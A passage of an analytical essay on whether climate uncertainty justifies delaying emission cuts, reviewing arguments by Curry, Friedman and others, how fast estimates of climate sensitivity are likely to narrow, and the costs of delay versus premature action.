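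Curry (2023) says in *Climate Uncertainty & Risk* that extreme weather has little if anything to do with global warming, and that regions should deal with it through economic development and better protection. She is right that a city exposed to floods needs defences now, whatever happens to emissions. But the IPCC's figures show that global warming does affect hot extremes.

Skeptical Science argued in reply to Curry that in risk management "uncertainty is not our friend". That is a good answer to anyone who finds uncertainty reassuring, but it doesn't address her point about the costs of policy, which are also uncertain.

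Her position is in tension with her 2010 definition of a wicked problem, which says that nobody can solve one by trial and error and that there is no real test of whether a solution worked. A flexible policy needs such tests. Small local measures can provide them, since a farmer can see whether a seasonal forecast helped. Nobody can see the effect of one country's carbon tax in the global temperature record, so a government would have to judge the tax by emissions. A government also can't reverse the emissions that small steps allow, even if it later reverses the steps themselves.

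### A decade of preparation

In 1993, a year after the United Nations climate convention, governments were debating whether rich countries should commit to emission targets and timetables. Lempert and Hammitt (1993), in *Global warming, let's take this decade to prepare*, argued that research on low-emission technology, institutional reform, and technical aid to developing countries mattered more in the near term than such commitments. These measures were meant to make large worldwide cuts easier later, if they proved necessary. Lempert and Hammitt acknowledged that delay might limit future options. Climate scientists had already argued in 1991 about how much harm a ten-year delay would do.

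This proposal depends less than Koonin's on scientific discovery. Even if climate science had made no progress by 2003, governments would have been better able to cut emissions. But it assumes the preparation would happen without targets. If low-emission technology gets cheaper mainly because companies build and sell a lot of it, then postponing the demand also postpones the preparation. The proposal also had an end date. Anyone who wants another decade of preparation today has to show that waiting ten more years would do little harm, because the original argument was about the 1990s.

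### Leaving it to richer successors

In *Climate*, the economist David Friedman makes the most explicit economic argument for waiting. He doubts we can be sure that warming does net harm. A warmer world has longer growing seasons and milder winters, and one published probability distribution for the damage from an extra tonne of carbon dioxide extends below zero. He argues that any harm will fall on people who are richer than we are and have better technology. A metre of sea-level rise tomorrow could be a serious problem for Bangladesh, but if the country grows as China has since Mao's death, it will easily afford the dikes. Friedman accepts that waiting raises the cost of dealing with the problem, but it also brings information, and he concludes that uncertainty that will shrink over time is an argument against immediate action.

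That conclusion is too quick, because expected learning can also favour doing more today if inaction would be harder to undo than action. Friedman wants governments to treat climate policy as a form of sequential analysis, in which one decides after every test whether to continue testing. The method began with a US Navy captain who objected, during the Second World War, to a rule that inspectors test a fixed number of rounds from each batch of ammunition. If 51 duds in 10,000 rounds are enough to fail a batch, and the first 51 rounds are all duds, there is no reason to test the rest. The statistician Abraham Wald developed this idea into sequential analysis. But emissions continue while scientists gather evidence, whereas a batch of ammunition can sit in a warehouse during the tests.

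Friedman's advice has also become less strict. In *Contra Nordhaus*, Friedman (2014) opposes any action that could be justified only by believing that warming has large net costs, until the evidence is much better. In the later essay, he supposes we are confident that a tonne of emissions does at least $5 of damage, and says that measures costing less than $5 a tonne would be worth taking now. An ideal policy might start with a modest carbon tax and adjust it every year. This is hard to reconcile with his doubts about whether warming is harmful at all. If the lowest plausible damage is below zero, his rule doesn't justify any measure with a positive cost. He also doubts that real governments would follow an ideal policy. The United States, for example, still turns more than a third of its maize into ethanol, although researchers concluded that this doesn't cut emissions.

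Friedman argues that delay is cheap, using a figure from William Nordhaus, who favours acting now. Nordhaus estimated that waiting fifty years to start cutting emissions would cost $4.1 trillion. In *Nordhaus v. Nordhaus v. Nordhaus*, Friedman spreads this cost over 250 years and gets $16 billion a year, or about 0.02% of world output. He had first spread it only to 2100, which gave $48 billion a year.

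Bob Murphy, an economist who also opposes Nordhaus's carbon tax, objected to that first attempt in Consulting by RPM's *Let's Be Careful With "Spreading Out" Damages* (2014). He pointed out that the $4.1 trillion is a present value, so converting it into annual payments means adding interest. At 3% over 85 years, the payments come to about $134 billion a year. Friedman correctly answered that one has to discount future output as well, but his simple division works only if the economy grows as fast as the discount rate. With growth of 2% and a discount rate of 4%, roughly the average in Nordhaus's model, the cost over 250 years is about 0.1% of output a year, which is five times Friedman's figure but still small. However, this is a central estimate from one economic model, so it doesn't show how much waiting would cost if the climate turned out to be very sensitive.

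### Which premises each proposal needs

| Proposal | Information arrives in time | Delay is cheap | Early action is costly and hard to reverse | Information could change the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koonin | Needed, though he warns that the climate may change faster than our understanding improves | Needed for costly measures; he gives no estimate | Needed for everything beyond "no regrets" measures | Needed for costly measures |
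| Curry | Hardly needed for climate models; needed for feedback on policies | Needed, because emissions continue | Central to her case | Needed for adjusting policies |
| Lempert and Hammitt | Useful, but preparation has value without it | Needed for one decade | Needed for early targets | Needed for deciding whether to make large cuts |
| Friedman | Central to his case | Central; he estimates 0.02% of world output a year | Central, and he expects governments to choose bad policies | Central; even the sign of the damage could change |

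All four proposals need delay to be cheap, at least for a while, and only Friedman puts a number on it.

### Who has to prove what

In statistics, the null hypothesis is the default that stands until the evidence overturns it. In attribution studies, this default is usually that people had no influence. Trenberth (2011), in *Attribution of climate variations and trends to human influences and natural variability*, proposed reversing it because he thought scientists too often accepted it when it was false. Curry (2011), in *Nullifying the climate null hypothesis*, responded by proposing to abandon hypothesis tests. Allen (2011), in *In defense of the traditional null hypothesis*, called Trenberth's proposal misguided and Curry's even worse. He argued that human influence makes some weather events more likely and others less likely, and that researchers should find out which.

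Neither default helps much in deciding policy. Failing to rule out zero human influence doesn't make zero the best estimate, and Trenberth himself thought it more useful to estimate how large the influence is.

In 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, said that measuring human influence precisely was very challenging and that he would not agree it was a primary contributor to warming. Journalists reported this as denial. Curry defended it as "non-belief", meaning that he was suspending judgement rather than believing the claim was false. The distinction is real, but emissions continue while a government suspends judgement. If it does nothing about carbon dioxide because the size of the effect is unproven, its policy is the same as if the effect were zero.

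Uncertainty about warming does not mean that it will probably be small, and it can raise the expected damage. The illustrative probabilities for climate sensitivity given earlier were 50% for 2.5 °C and 25% each for 1.5 °C and 4.5 °C. If damage grows with the square of warming, these cases produce 6.25, 2.25 and 20.25 units of damage respectively, and the probability-weighted average is 8.75. That is 40% more than in the most likely case and nearly four times as much as in the mildest. A different damage curve would change the numbers, but as long as damage grows faster than warming, warming above the most likely value adds more damage than an equal shortfall would avoid.

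This still doesn't show that strong action is right. NECSI's *Climate models and precautionary measures*, from a group of complexity researchers, argues that once an effect is large enough to matter, those who deny that it is harmful must prove it. The paper therefore supports reducing emissions whatever the models predict. But its rule doesn't tell a government whether to take ten years or sixty, and the costs could be very different. An energy system is also complex, and changing it too fast could do unforeseen damage. In 2025 the US Climate Working Group likewise warned of "excessively aggressive mitigation policies", in a passage quoted in *Credible Climate Planning*.

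Project Syndicate's *Uncertainty and Action on Climate Change* points out that governments don't usually treat uncertainty as a reason to postpone action on terrorism, nuclear proliferation or inflation. The complaint about double standards is fair, but governments don't always respond well to uncertain threats, as with the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Michael Levi of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, prefers policies that work across many possible futures. Scientific American's *Coping with deep climate uncertainty* reports that he also warned against choosing very disruptive policies only because weaker ones would be inadequate if the climate proved unexpectedly sensitive. He argued that such disruptive policies have a high risk of failing. If voters repealed one after a few years, emissions could stay high in the case it was meant to guard against.

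## How fast more precise estimates can be expected

Koonin's and Friedman's arguments both depend on better estimates arriving while governments can still use them. Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the best quantity for testing whether this will happen, because scientists have published ranges for it since 1979, and researchers have tried to forecast progress on it more often than on any other estimate. It is a hard test, though, because sensitivity depends partly on the deep ocean, which takes centuries to warm.

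### Forty years with almost the same range

In 1979 a US National Academy of Sciences committee, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, estimated climate sensitivity using two early climate models. According to Sherwood and Forest (2024), *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?*, the committee kept the models' average as its best guess, asked how far the processes missing from them could shift it, and allowed a wide margin. Its range was 1.5 to 4.5 °C, the same as the IPCC's "likely" range in 2013.

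Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University quoted by Skeptical Science, rejects the idea that uncertainty has stayed the same since the late 1970s. The IPCC could at least attach a probability to the range, which the Charney committee had not clearly done.

The standstill arose partly because IPCC authors review published research and may not do their own, which limited how far they could combine the evidence statistically. Estimates from the temperature record tended to be lower than those from models and past climates, and a wide range covered them all.

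The physics is also awkward. Sensitivity is roughly

equilibrium climate sensitivity ≈ 4 ÷ *λ*

where 4 watts per square metre is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, and *λ* is the extra heat the planet sheds for each degree of warming. If *λ* is 1.33, sensitivity is 3 °C. If *λ* is 0.3 higher, sensitivity falls to about 2.5 °C, but if it is 0.3 lower, sensitivity rises to 3.9 °C. A symmetrical error in *λ* therefore becomes a lopsided error in sensitivity, with a long upper tail. Kelly and Tan (2013), in *Learning and Climate Feedbacks*, credit this point to Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker, who concluded in 2007 that the uncertainty would be difficult to resolve.

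The range finally narrowed in 2020, when Sherwood and 24 other scientists published an assessment that combined all the main lines of evidence. They estimated how probable the whole body of evidence would be under each possible value of sensitivity, rather than looking for a consensus among existing estimates. Their likely range was 2.6 to 3.9 °C, less than half as wide as the IPCC's in 2013. (This range is for "effective" sensitivity, a slightly different measure. For equilibrium sensitivity, they gave 2.6 to 4.1 °C.) The combined evidence counted against low values. High values were hard to reconcile with what is known about clouds and other processes, and they implied more warming since the last ice age than had occurred. The IPCC largely followed in 2021 with a best estimate of 3 °C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C, figures that justdean quotes.

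According to Sherwood and Forest, the improvement came partly from new evidence and partly from the new method. The method's contribution makes it hard to extrapolate from the improvement, because better statistics didn't require another decade of warming, and scientists can't make the same gain from them twice.

Several later studies have reported still narrower ranges. Sherwood and Forest don't accept them, because each rests on one plausible set of assumptions and leaves out the uncertainty about whether those assumptions are right. For example, Nicholas Lewis found a lower and narrower range in 2022 after he largely rejected the idea that the pattern of ocean temperatures had held back warming, and lowered his estimate of aerosol cooling. Sherwood is defending his own assessment, so he isn't neutral, but the objection is good and applies equally to narrow ranges with high values. Boardman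 and colleagues note that estimates of both transient and equilibrium warming vary more across the latest generation of climate models than across the previous one.

### How a noisy temperature record narrows a range

Most forecasts of learning use Bayesian updating, a rule for revising probabilities when new evidence comes in. For climate sensitivity it works like this:

1. Give each possible value of sensitivity a probability. This set of probabilities is the prior.
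2. Use a climate model to work out what temperature each value predicts for the coming year.
3. Measure the temperature, and multiply the probability of each value by how likely that value made the measurement.
4. Rescale the results so that they add up to 100%. They become the prior for the following year.

Natural variability makes step 3 weak until the predictions separate, so learning starts slowly and then speeds up. Suppose that only two values are possible, 3 °C and 4.5 °C, each with a 50% chance at the start, and that weather scatters the annual global temperature around its expected value with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C. In an early year, the predictions for the two values might be only 0.02 °C apart. Even a measurement exactly equal to the lower prediction would then raise the probability of 3 °C only from 50% to 50.5%. Once the predictions are 0.2 °C apart, such a measurement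 would raise it from 50% to 88%.

A warm year is often followed by another warm year, so ten years of real measurements contain less information than ten independent years would.

The ocean adds a second difficulty, because surface temperature depends on how much heat the ocean takes up as well as on climate sensitivity. A very sensitive climate whose ocean absorbs a lot of heat can, for decades, warm at the same rate as a less sensitive climate whose ocean absorbs little. Measurements of ocean heat only partly distinguish the two, because the deep ocean has hardly begun to respond.

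### Eight years, ninety years or thousands

In *Bayesian learning, growth, and pollution*, Kelly and Kolstad (1999) built this kind of learning into an integrated assessment model, which combines models of the economy and the climate. Their planner doesn't know the ocean's heat capacity and has to infer it from temperatures disturbed by random weather. Kelly and Tan report that learning took about 90 years.

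In *The Climate Change Learning Curve*, Leach (2007) modeled a planner who is uncertain about both how strongly temperature responds to carbon dioxide and how long a random warm or cool spell persists. A run of warm decades could then come from emissions or from a natural fluctuation that fades slowly, and the time needed to learn rose to the order of thousands of years. The planner works from the temperature record, while real scientists also have satellites, ice cores and cloud physics, so this figure shouldn't be read as a forecast. It does show how much the optimistic results depend on assuming that only one number is unknown.

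Kelly and Tan make the best case for fast learning. They distinguish between finding the exact value of climate sensitivity and ruling out dangerously high values. In their model, a planner needs 50 to 100 years to find the value to within 5%. But if the true value is moderate, the planner can reject anything above about 4.3 °C with 99% confidence in less than a decade, because each year of moderate warming is evidence against extreme values, which had little probability to begin with. For 99.9% confidence, the expected time across all the values the planner considers possible is about 17 years.

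This result matters to supporters of waiting because the extreme values are a large part of the reason to hurry. But it rests on a simple model, with one equation for temperature, no aerosols, and sensitivity as the only unknown property of the climate. Learning since 2013 hasn't matched the faster figure. In a Skeptical Science article, members of the 2020 assessment put the chance that sensitivity exceeds 4.5 °C at 6 to 18%. The upper limit in Cooper and colleagues' 2026 estimate still depends on the starting assumption. Either learning is slower in reality than in the model, or sensitivity is not moderate, which would be worrying.

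Urban, Holden and colleagues (2014), in *Historical and future learning about climate sensitivity*, used measurements of ocean heat as well as temperature. They ran "perfect model" experiments, in which researchers choose a true sensitivity, generate artificial observations with a climate model, and then see how long it takes to recover the truth using the same model. They found that observers could statistically distinguish

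- 1.5 °C from 3 °C by 2030;
- 3 °C from 4.5 °C by 2040;
- 4.5 °C from 6 °C by 2065.

Unfortunately, a government would learn first whether it could relax, and last whether it faced a very bad case or an even worse one. Other evidence already provides much of the answer expected in 2030, since the 2020 assessment gave sensitivities below 2 °C a chance of less than 5%. Urban and colleagues note that their dates are optimistic because they assume heat measurements for the whole ocean, and pessimistic because they rely on simple physics and global averages. A perfect-model test also doesn't account for the possibility that the model is wrong.

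### Why the dangerous values are the slowest to learn

In *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow*, Adam Bauer and two colleagues explain this ordering with a two-layer model. The layer representing the atmosphere and upper ocean adjusts to a change in forcing in about ten years, while the deep ocean takes about two hundred. They generated artificial observations of temperature and ocean heat for 2020–2050 under a medium emissions scenario, then fitted the model to them 500 times with different starting guesses. Unlike earlier researchers, they treated every property of the model as uncertain, including the heat capacity of the deep ocean and the forcing from carbon dioxide.

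With a true equilibrium sensitivity of 3 °C, thirty years of observations shrank the 5–95% range for that sensitivity by 42%. The range for the transient climate response shrank by 65%, and the range for warming in 2100 narrowed from 1.6 to about 0.5 °C, partly because 2050 is closer to 2100. People making decisions about this century's warming can therefore expect a greater gain in precision than people who want to know where the temperature will eventually settle.

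The results for equilibrium sensitivity depend heavily on its true value. If that value is low, the 5–95% range in 2100 is 1.16 °C wide and centred close to it. If it is about 5 °C, the range in 2100 is still 2.9 °C wide, and the central estimate is off by about 16%. The range for the transient response narrows to between 33 and 44% of its original width by 2050, whatever the true value.

The reason is that a sensitive climate does more of its warming late. In the two-layer model,

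slow warming ÷ fast warming ≈ *γ* ÷ *λ*

where *γ* measures how easily heat moves into the deep ocean and *λ* is again the heat shed per degree. High sensitivity means a small *λ*, which makes the slow share larger. Bauer and colleagues calculate that the slow part makes up about 42% of the eventual warming when sensitivity is low and about 56% when it is high. Nearly all the evidence available this century concerns the fast part.

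These figures are also optimistic. The experiment assumes that *λ* stays constant, but it shifts with the pattern of ocean warming, and Bauer and colleagues expect that including these shifts would slow the learning. Their model also leaves out surprises such as faster permafrost thaw.

### Learning by running the experiment

Bauer and colleagues give two reasons why the next few decades should be more informative than the last few. Carbon dioxide will keep accumulating, so the warming it causes will stand out more from natural fluctuations. Aerosol pollution will probably decline, so it will hide less of that warming. Cleaner air is worth having anyway, but the extra carbon dioxide is what an offsetting policy is meant to prevent. If the world waits for clearer estimates, some of the added clarity will therefore come from additional warming.

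The figures from Urban and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much warming waiting would add. By 2040, observers could tell a climate sensitivity of 3 °C from one of 4.5 °C. If the world kept emitting 42 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year until then, it would emit about 590 billion tonnes from now on and add about 0.26 °C at the IPCC's central estimate of warming per tonne. Continuing until 2065, to tell 4.5 °C from 6 °C, would add about 0.7 °C. At the upper end of the IPCC's likely range it would add 1.0 °C, which is the more relevant figure if the climate turns out to be that sensitive.

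Not all of this can fairly be attributed to learning, because most people emit carbon dioxide for other reasons. If emissions fell quickly, scientists would still collect data and learn from it, though probably more slowly. There would also be less need for a precise estimate. Sherwood and Forest note that climate sensitivity affects how much the planet warms before net emissions reach zero but matters little for surface temperature after that. The warming that aerosols still mask then becomes more important.

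### When new evidence makes an estimate worse

More evidence can make scientists less certain, or more confident of something false. Researchers call both "negative learning". Resources for the Future, an American research institute, uses the term in the first sense in a tutorial on climate sensitivity.

The IPCC has widened its range for climate sensitivity once. It raised the lower limit from 1.5 to 2 °C in 2007 and moved it back to 1.5 °C in 2013. In simulations by Bauer and colleagues, thirty years of observations could also leave the range up to 9% wider when the true sensitivity was high. A wider range is inconvenient for a government that was waiting for a narrower one, but it is an improvement if the old range was too narrow.

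An uncertainty range that misses the true value is more dangerous, and the ozone layer is the best-known case. By the early 1980s, models projected less ozone loss from the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in aerosol cans and refrigerators than they had before. In 1984 the US National Research Council put the eventual loss at only 2 to 4% if emissions stayed at their 1980 level. No one had yet observed a decline in total ozone, and many governments took the lower projections as support for waiting to learn more. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss over Antarctica. The models had left out chemical reactions on the surface of cloud particles. Losses further from the pole later exceeded predictions too.

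*Learning about ozone depletion* (2008) argues that science is most likely to mislead policymakers in this way when observations are few and the models of a complex system are simple. The ozone case is a limited guide to climate policy. Everyone understood in 1984 that growing emissions would mean greater ozone losses, so the projections never implied that CFCs were harmless. An omitted process could also make a model too alarming. But Bayesian updating doesn't protect against errors in either direction, because if the model lacks an important process, each new observation can narrow the range around the wrong value.

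Something similar may have happened recently with the transient climate response. Gyuleva and colleagues calculate that estimates based on temperature trends ending in 2014 were about 0.3 °C too low, partly because of natural variability. If they are right, people who relied on the upper limits of those estimates were too confident. This is still unsettled, given the lower estimate by Boardman and colleagues.

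### What could speed up the learning

Sherwood and Forest argue that a more accurate figure for past warming would make very little difference to estimates of sensitivity, because its error is already small compared with the other sources of error. The same is true of a more accurate figure for the planet's current energy imbalance, the gap between the heat it absorbs and the heat it gives off. The difficulty is working out what these measurements imply about sensitivity.

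They see more promise in the following:

- **Clouds.** Researchers are starting to use machine learning on the enormous satellite archives, which could show how clouds respond to warming and to aerosols.
- **Aerosols.** Scientists need to know how much pollution cools the planet today and how hazy the air was before industrialisation. There are essentially no measurements of the earlier air, and waiting won't produce any.
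- **Past climates.** More computer simulations of the usual kind would add little. Better evidence of what the temperatures were, and of what drove them, would add a lot.
- **Starting assumptions.** In the 2020 assessment, switching between two priors that different scientists favoured moved a limit of the range as much as leaving out a whole line of evidence.

A 2015 study led by Gunnar Myhre, cited by Bauer and colleagues, found that better knowledge of human forcing could soon cut the uncertainty in the transient response by as much as half. In *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint* (2025), Myhre, Hodnebrog and Loeb reported that climate models with low sensitivity fail to reproduce the satellite record of the energy imbalance from 2001 to 2023.

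That record is just over two decades long, but its length is no longer the main problem. Gyuleva and colleagues find that climate models differ so much in the sunlight they absorb and the heat they emit that natural variability barely affects the comparison. They write that "waiting longer will not help the signal to emerge". Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from disagreement among the models, which waiting alone will not resolve.

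Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reports that the measured imbalance is now almost double what models predicted, possibly because the models mishandle ocean temperature patterns or aerosols. Scientists need the satellites to find out which, but Vrouwenvelder warns in *Climate change could be more severe than previously predicted* that several of them are due for decommissioning. A government that postpones its climate policy to learn more, and then lets the satellites go without replacing them, may end up with neither the policy nor the knowledge.

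### What climate research cannot settle

Even a perfect estimate of climate sensitivity would leave future emissions unknown. IntelliNews' *Climate modellers cut the worst case for the first time* reports that the scenarios published in April 2026 for the next IPCC assessment dropped the highest emissions pathway. The modellers judged it implausible because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. The top of the range for future warming can therefore come down without any discovery about the climate, and policies that governments adopted before the science was precise are part of the reason.

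Sensitivity also leaves out things that climate research can study but hasn't yet resolved. By definition it takes the amount of carbon dioxide as given, so it excludes carbon that forests or oceans might release as they warm. It doesn't measure how rainfall will change in a particular country, either.

Damage is even harder to estimate in advance. Researchers can study how hot years affect harvests and deaths, but no society has lived with 3 °C of warming for decades. The losses in such a society would depend on what people had built, where they lived and how well they had adapted, and the dispute over how heavily to discount those losses would remain.

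## What delay costs and what premature action costs

Waiting for a better estimate makes sense if the expected cost of delay is smaller than the expected cost of a hasty mistake. *Perceived uncertainty and the response to global warming* describes the dispute in roughly these terms and accepts that either side could in principle be right. Climate scientists were already arguing in 1991 about how large the two costs are.

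### The 1991 dispute

In April 1990 the climate modeller Michael Schlesinger attended a White House conference on global change, where he heard two opposing policy positions. He thought neither rested on a scientific evaluation, so he and Xingjian Jiang, a graduate researcher at the University of Illinois, set out to calculate how urgent the problem was.

*A Phased‐in approach to greenhouse‐gas‐induced climatic change* (Schlesinger and Jiang, 1991) estimates how a ten-year delay in moving to lower emissions would affect warming. The IPCC had recently published four emission scenarios. Scenario A was "business as usual", and B, C and D had progressively lower emissions. Using a simple model of the atmosphere and ocean, Schlesinger and Jiang moved emissions from scenario A to one of the others over 20 years, then repeated the run with the move starting ten years later. The delay lost at most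 5% of the potential reduction in warming at every climate sensitivity they tried, from 0.5 to 4.5 °C.

In degrees, the loss from delay does depend on sensitivity. If sensitivity was 4.5 °C, the IPCC projections used in the calculation had the planet warming between 1990 and 2100 by 5.15 °C under the highest scenario and 1.61 °C under the lowest. The loss is 5% of that difference, or about 0.18 °C. With a sensitivity of 1.5 °C, it is about 0.08 °C. *Keep Cool*, in the magazine Reason, misreported the result as temperatures in 2100 being only 5% higher. Five per cent of 1.61 °C is 0.08 °C, less than half of the possible loss at high sensitivity.

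The loss is small partly because the scenarios were close together in 1990 and diverged later. Suppose the gap in emissions between two scenarios starts at zero in 1990 and widens steadily until 2100. Delaying a 20-year transition from the higher scenario to the lower one by ten years then forgoes only about 2.5% of the total reduction in emissions. Delay would forgo a larger share today because the gap between current emissions and zero is already large. If emissions would otherwise stay level until 2100, and a 20-year transition could take them to zero, a ten-year delay forgoes about 16% of the reduction.

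Three climate researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, James Risbey, Mark Handel and Peter Stone, objected in the journal Eos. One of their pieces was titled *Do we know what difference a delay makes?* Webster and Jacoby (2000), in *Should we wait for more data?*, cite the exchange as a good example of how people reduce climate policy to a choice between acting now and waiting until the uncertainty shrinks. The question Risbey, Handel and Stone asked is fair, because a simple model with a smooth response cannot show an abrupt change, and the temperature in 2100 doesn't show how fast the planet warmed to reach it.

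The atmospheric chemist Ralph Cicerone told the Los Angeles Times, in *Global Warming Action Seen Not Urgent* (1991), that Schlesinger had written the study before other researchers suggested that sulphur pollution was masking some of the warming. Schlesinger said he was working "night and day" to include the effect.

### The condition that the cuts would begin

The 5% figure assumes that serious cuts begin in year ten and that emissions, despite starting from a higher level, fall to exactly where they would have been without the delay by the end of the transition. Schlesinger openly acknowledged the first assumption, telling the Los Angeles Times that the result supported a phased approach and that "If we squander the time we have, then it will be too late". He wanted a crash programme of research in the meantime. He worried that the country might buy far more insurance than it needed, since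 one study had suggested that stabilising carbon dioxide could require the United States to return to eighteenth-century emissions.

John Firor of the National Center for Atmospheric Research thought the calculation might be perfectly sound but the politics were bad, because organising people to reduce emissions would take decades. A government that waited ten years to start would not see cuts as soon as the ten years were up.

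Firor was right. Global fossil emissions of carbon dioxide rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to about 25 billion in 2000, then by roughly 30% over the next decade, when the delayed transition should have been under way. They are now about 38 billion. The research programme did go ahead, but in 2001 the IPCC's range for climate sensitivity was still 1.5 to 4.5 °C.

In June 2001, President George W. Bush criticised the Kyoto Protocol for setting a timetable before anyone clearly understood the threat. Schlesinger disagreed. *Warming Threat Requires Action Now, Scientists Say* (Revkin, 2001) quotes him as saying that deep uncertainty would last a long time, and that a government which waited for it to fall below some threshold might find it "too late to do anything about it". This is less of a reversal than it looks, because he had attached the condition in 1991. But people who wanted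 to postpone cuts had found the earlier result useful, and nothing obliged anyone to carry out the second half of the plan. An administration source said at the time that the result would bolster the first President Bush's go-slow approach.

### What another decade adds

Ten years of carbon dioxide emissions at 40 billion tonnes a year, slightly below the current rate, total 400 billion tonnes. Based on the IPCC's estimate of warming per tonne, that would cause about 0.18 °C of warming, with a likely range of 0.11 to 0.25 °C.

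Forster and colleagues calculated that the remaining budget for an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C is 130 billion tonnes. A decade at this rate would use that budget three times over and overshoot the limit by about 0.12 °C. A similar calculation puts the budget for 2 °C at somewhat more than 1,000 billion tonnes, and a decade would use more than a third of it.

Waiting doesn't account for the whole 0.18 °C, because a government that acts today won't stop emitting immediately. The effect of a delay depends on what happens after it. For example, suppose the world has decided to emit no more than another 600 billion tonnes, and that once cuts begin, emissions fall by the same amount each year until they reach zero.

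| Cuts begin | Emitted before they begin (billion tonnes) | Left for the decline (billion tonnes) | Years from 40 billion to zero | Cut needed each year (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0 | 600 | 30 | 1.3 |
| In 5 years | 200 | 400 | 20 | 2.0 |
| In 10 years | 400 | 200 | 10 | 4.0 |
| In 15 years | 600 | 0 | none | impossible |

Each year of waiting takes two years off the time available for reducing emissions. If the decline started in ten years, fossil emissions would have to fall by about 4 billion tonnes every year for a decade, twice the fall in 2020, when the pandemic shut down much of the world economy.

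If the world instead waits ten years and still spreads the decline over 30 years, it emits 1,000 billion tonnes rather than 600 billion, which causes the full 0.18 °C of extra warming. Most real delays would probably fall between the two cases, with some extra warming and somewhat faster cuts.

Parry, Lowe and Hanson estimated the effect of delay in more detail for the United Nations climate talks in Poznań in 2008. They used a simple model tuned to eleven larger ones, let emissions follow a high scenario until a policy took hold, and then cut them by a fixed percentage each year. Moving the emissions peak from 2015 to 2025 raised median warming in 2100 by about half a degree for most of the rates of cutting they tested, and moving it to 2035 added about as much again. This is much more than the loss from delay that Schlesinger and Jiang found, mainly because emissions that peak later fall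 from a higher level at the same rate, so they stay above the earlier path.

Their results also imply that limiting warming since 1990 to 2.6 °C would require cutting emissions by 1% a year after a peak in 2015, 2% after a peak in 2025, or 4% after a peak in 2035, so the required rate doubles with each decade of delay. The half-degree figure is probably too high for a decade's delay today, since emissions have not grown as fast as the high scenario assumed. The Global Carbon Project projects a small fall in fossil emissions for 2026, though a single year's fall wouldn't show that they have peaked.

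### Power stations that outlast the delay

Waiting also adds to the equipment there is to close down later, a problem known as carbon lock-in. In *Climate Protection Policies*, a World Resources Institute report from the time of the Kyoto negotiations, Austin argued that without a policy, companies keep investing in new equipment that will be too carbon-intensive to be economical later. Austin was responding to the claim that early action would force companies to scrap equipment before it wore out.

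A one-gigawatt coal-fired power station emits roughly 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or about 200 million tonnes over 40 years. Whether it runs that long depends largely on whether its owner has already paid for it. Suppose coal power costs $60 per megawatt-hour, half for building the plant and half for running it, clean power costs $65, and coal emits one tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. Before construction, a carbon price just over $5 a tonne makes clean power the cheaper choice. After construction, the owner can't recover the $30 for building the plant, and so compares only the $30 running cost with the $65 for clean power. Closing the plant then takes a carbon price above $35 a tonne.

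The same example supports part of the case for waiting. Replacing the existing plant costs society $35 per tonne avoided, while avoiding the next plant costs $5. A government that starts by closing young power stations spends its money badly, because it could get most of the benefit for much less by letting existing plants run and refusing to build new ones. The fear of scrapping capital is therefore a good reason to be patient with existing equipment, but not to delay rules for new equipment.

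The IPCC estimated in 2022 that the world's existing fossil-fuel infrastructure would emit about 660 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over the rest of its normal life, and about 850 billion if companies also built the plants then planned. Both figures are several times the carbon budget that now remains for limiting warming to 1.5 °C. A government that adopts that limit will have to retire some infrastructure early even if it acts now, and further delay will increase the amount.

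### What a hasty policy can waste

If the climate proves less sensitive than expected, some of the spending on an offsetting policy will have been unnecessary. In *The Curious Role of “Learning” in Climate Policy*, Webster (2000) treats regret over this spending as the counterpart of regret at finding out too late that the effects are severe. How much money goes to waste depends on what it bought. A solar farm still produces electricity if climate sensitivity is low, and closing a coal plant still cleans the air. Austin counts cleaner air and energy savings among the benefits of starting early. A plant that captures carbon dioxide and pumps it underground has almost no other use, so the government loses nearly all the money it spent on the plant.

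Even useful equipment can be a bad purchase if the money would have done more elsewhere. A country that pays extra for its electricity has less for clinics, roads and flood defences. This matters most in poor countries, where an extra dollar of income does the most good. Delay also gives money time to earn a return. If cutting a tonne of emissions costs $100 both today and in ten years, a government earning 4% a year can cover the later cut by setting aside $68 now. If better technology also makes the cut 3% cheaper each year, it has to set aside only $50, half the cost of cutting the tonne today. Avoiding ten years of warming from that tonne is one reason to pay the difference, and there are others, but the difference is large.

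Haste also makes it easier to choose the wrong measure. Chapman and Khanna (2000) criticise a study for the United Nations Environment Programme that counted improved charcoal stoves as a "negative cost" option, meaning they would save more money than they cost. A pilot project had already stopped production because the stoves were complicated and slow to make and the raw materials were scarce. The climate benefit was also doubtful, at least where people harvest wood no faster than the forest grows, because burning that wood adds no net carbon dioxide. The American ethanol programme that Friedman complains about is a much more expensive mistake of this kind, and it has survived for decades because farmers depend on it.

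A government could reasonably conclude that it should try measures on a small scale before spending heavily. But people in the pilot project discovered the problems with the stoves by trying to make the stoves. A better estimate of human influence on the climate would not have revealed that the raw materials were scarce.

### The case for cutting later and reaching the same target

The most influential economic argument for delay accepts a strict limit on the outcome. Wigley, Richels and Edmonds (1996), in *Economic and environmental choices in the stabilization of atmospheric CO2 concentrations*, took several possible ceilings for carbon dioxide, from 350 to 750 parts per million, and looked for a sensible way to reach each of them. The IPCC had drawn paths on which emissions departed from business as usual almost at once. Wigley and colleagues drew paths that followed business as usual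 for some time, longer for the higher ceilings, and then fell more steeply. They gave four reasons why the later cuts should cost less:

- money invested elsewhere in the meantime earns a return;
- companies can replace power stations and factories when they wear out;
- low-carbon technology will be better and cheaper;
- forests and oceans have more time to absorb carbon dioxide that people emit early, so the world can emit more in total before it reaches a given concentration.

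This is a serious argument, and it would apply even if everyone knew the climate sensitivity exactly. Wigley and colleagues still recommended some action now. They wrote that new long-lived equipment would have to be less carbon-intensive than under business as usual, that cheap substitutes later would require sustained research now, and that governments should adopt "no regrets" measures immediately. They also recognised that the later path brings somewhat more warming on the way to the same ceiling.

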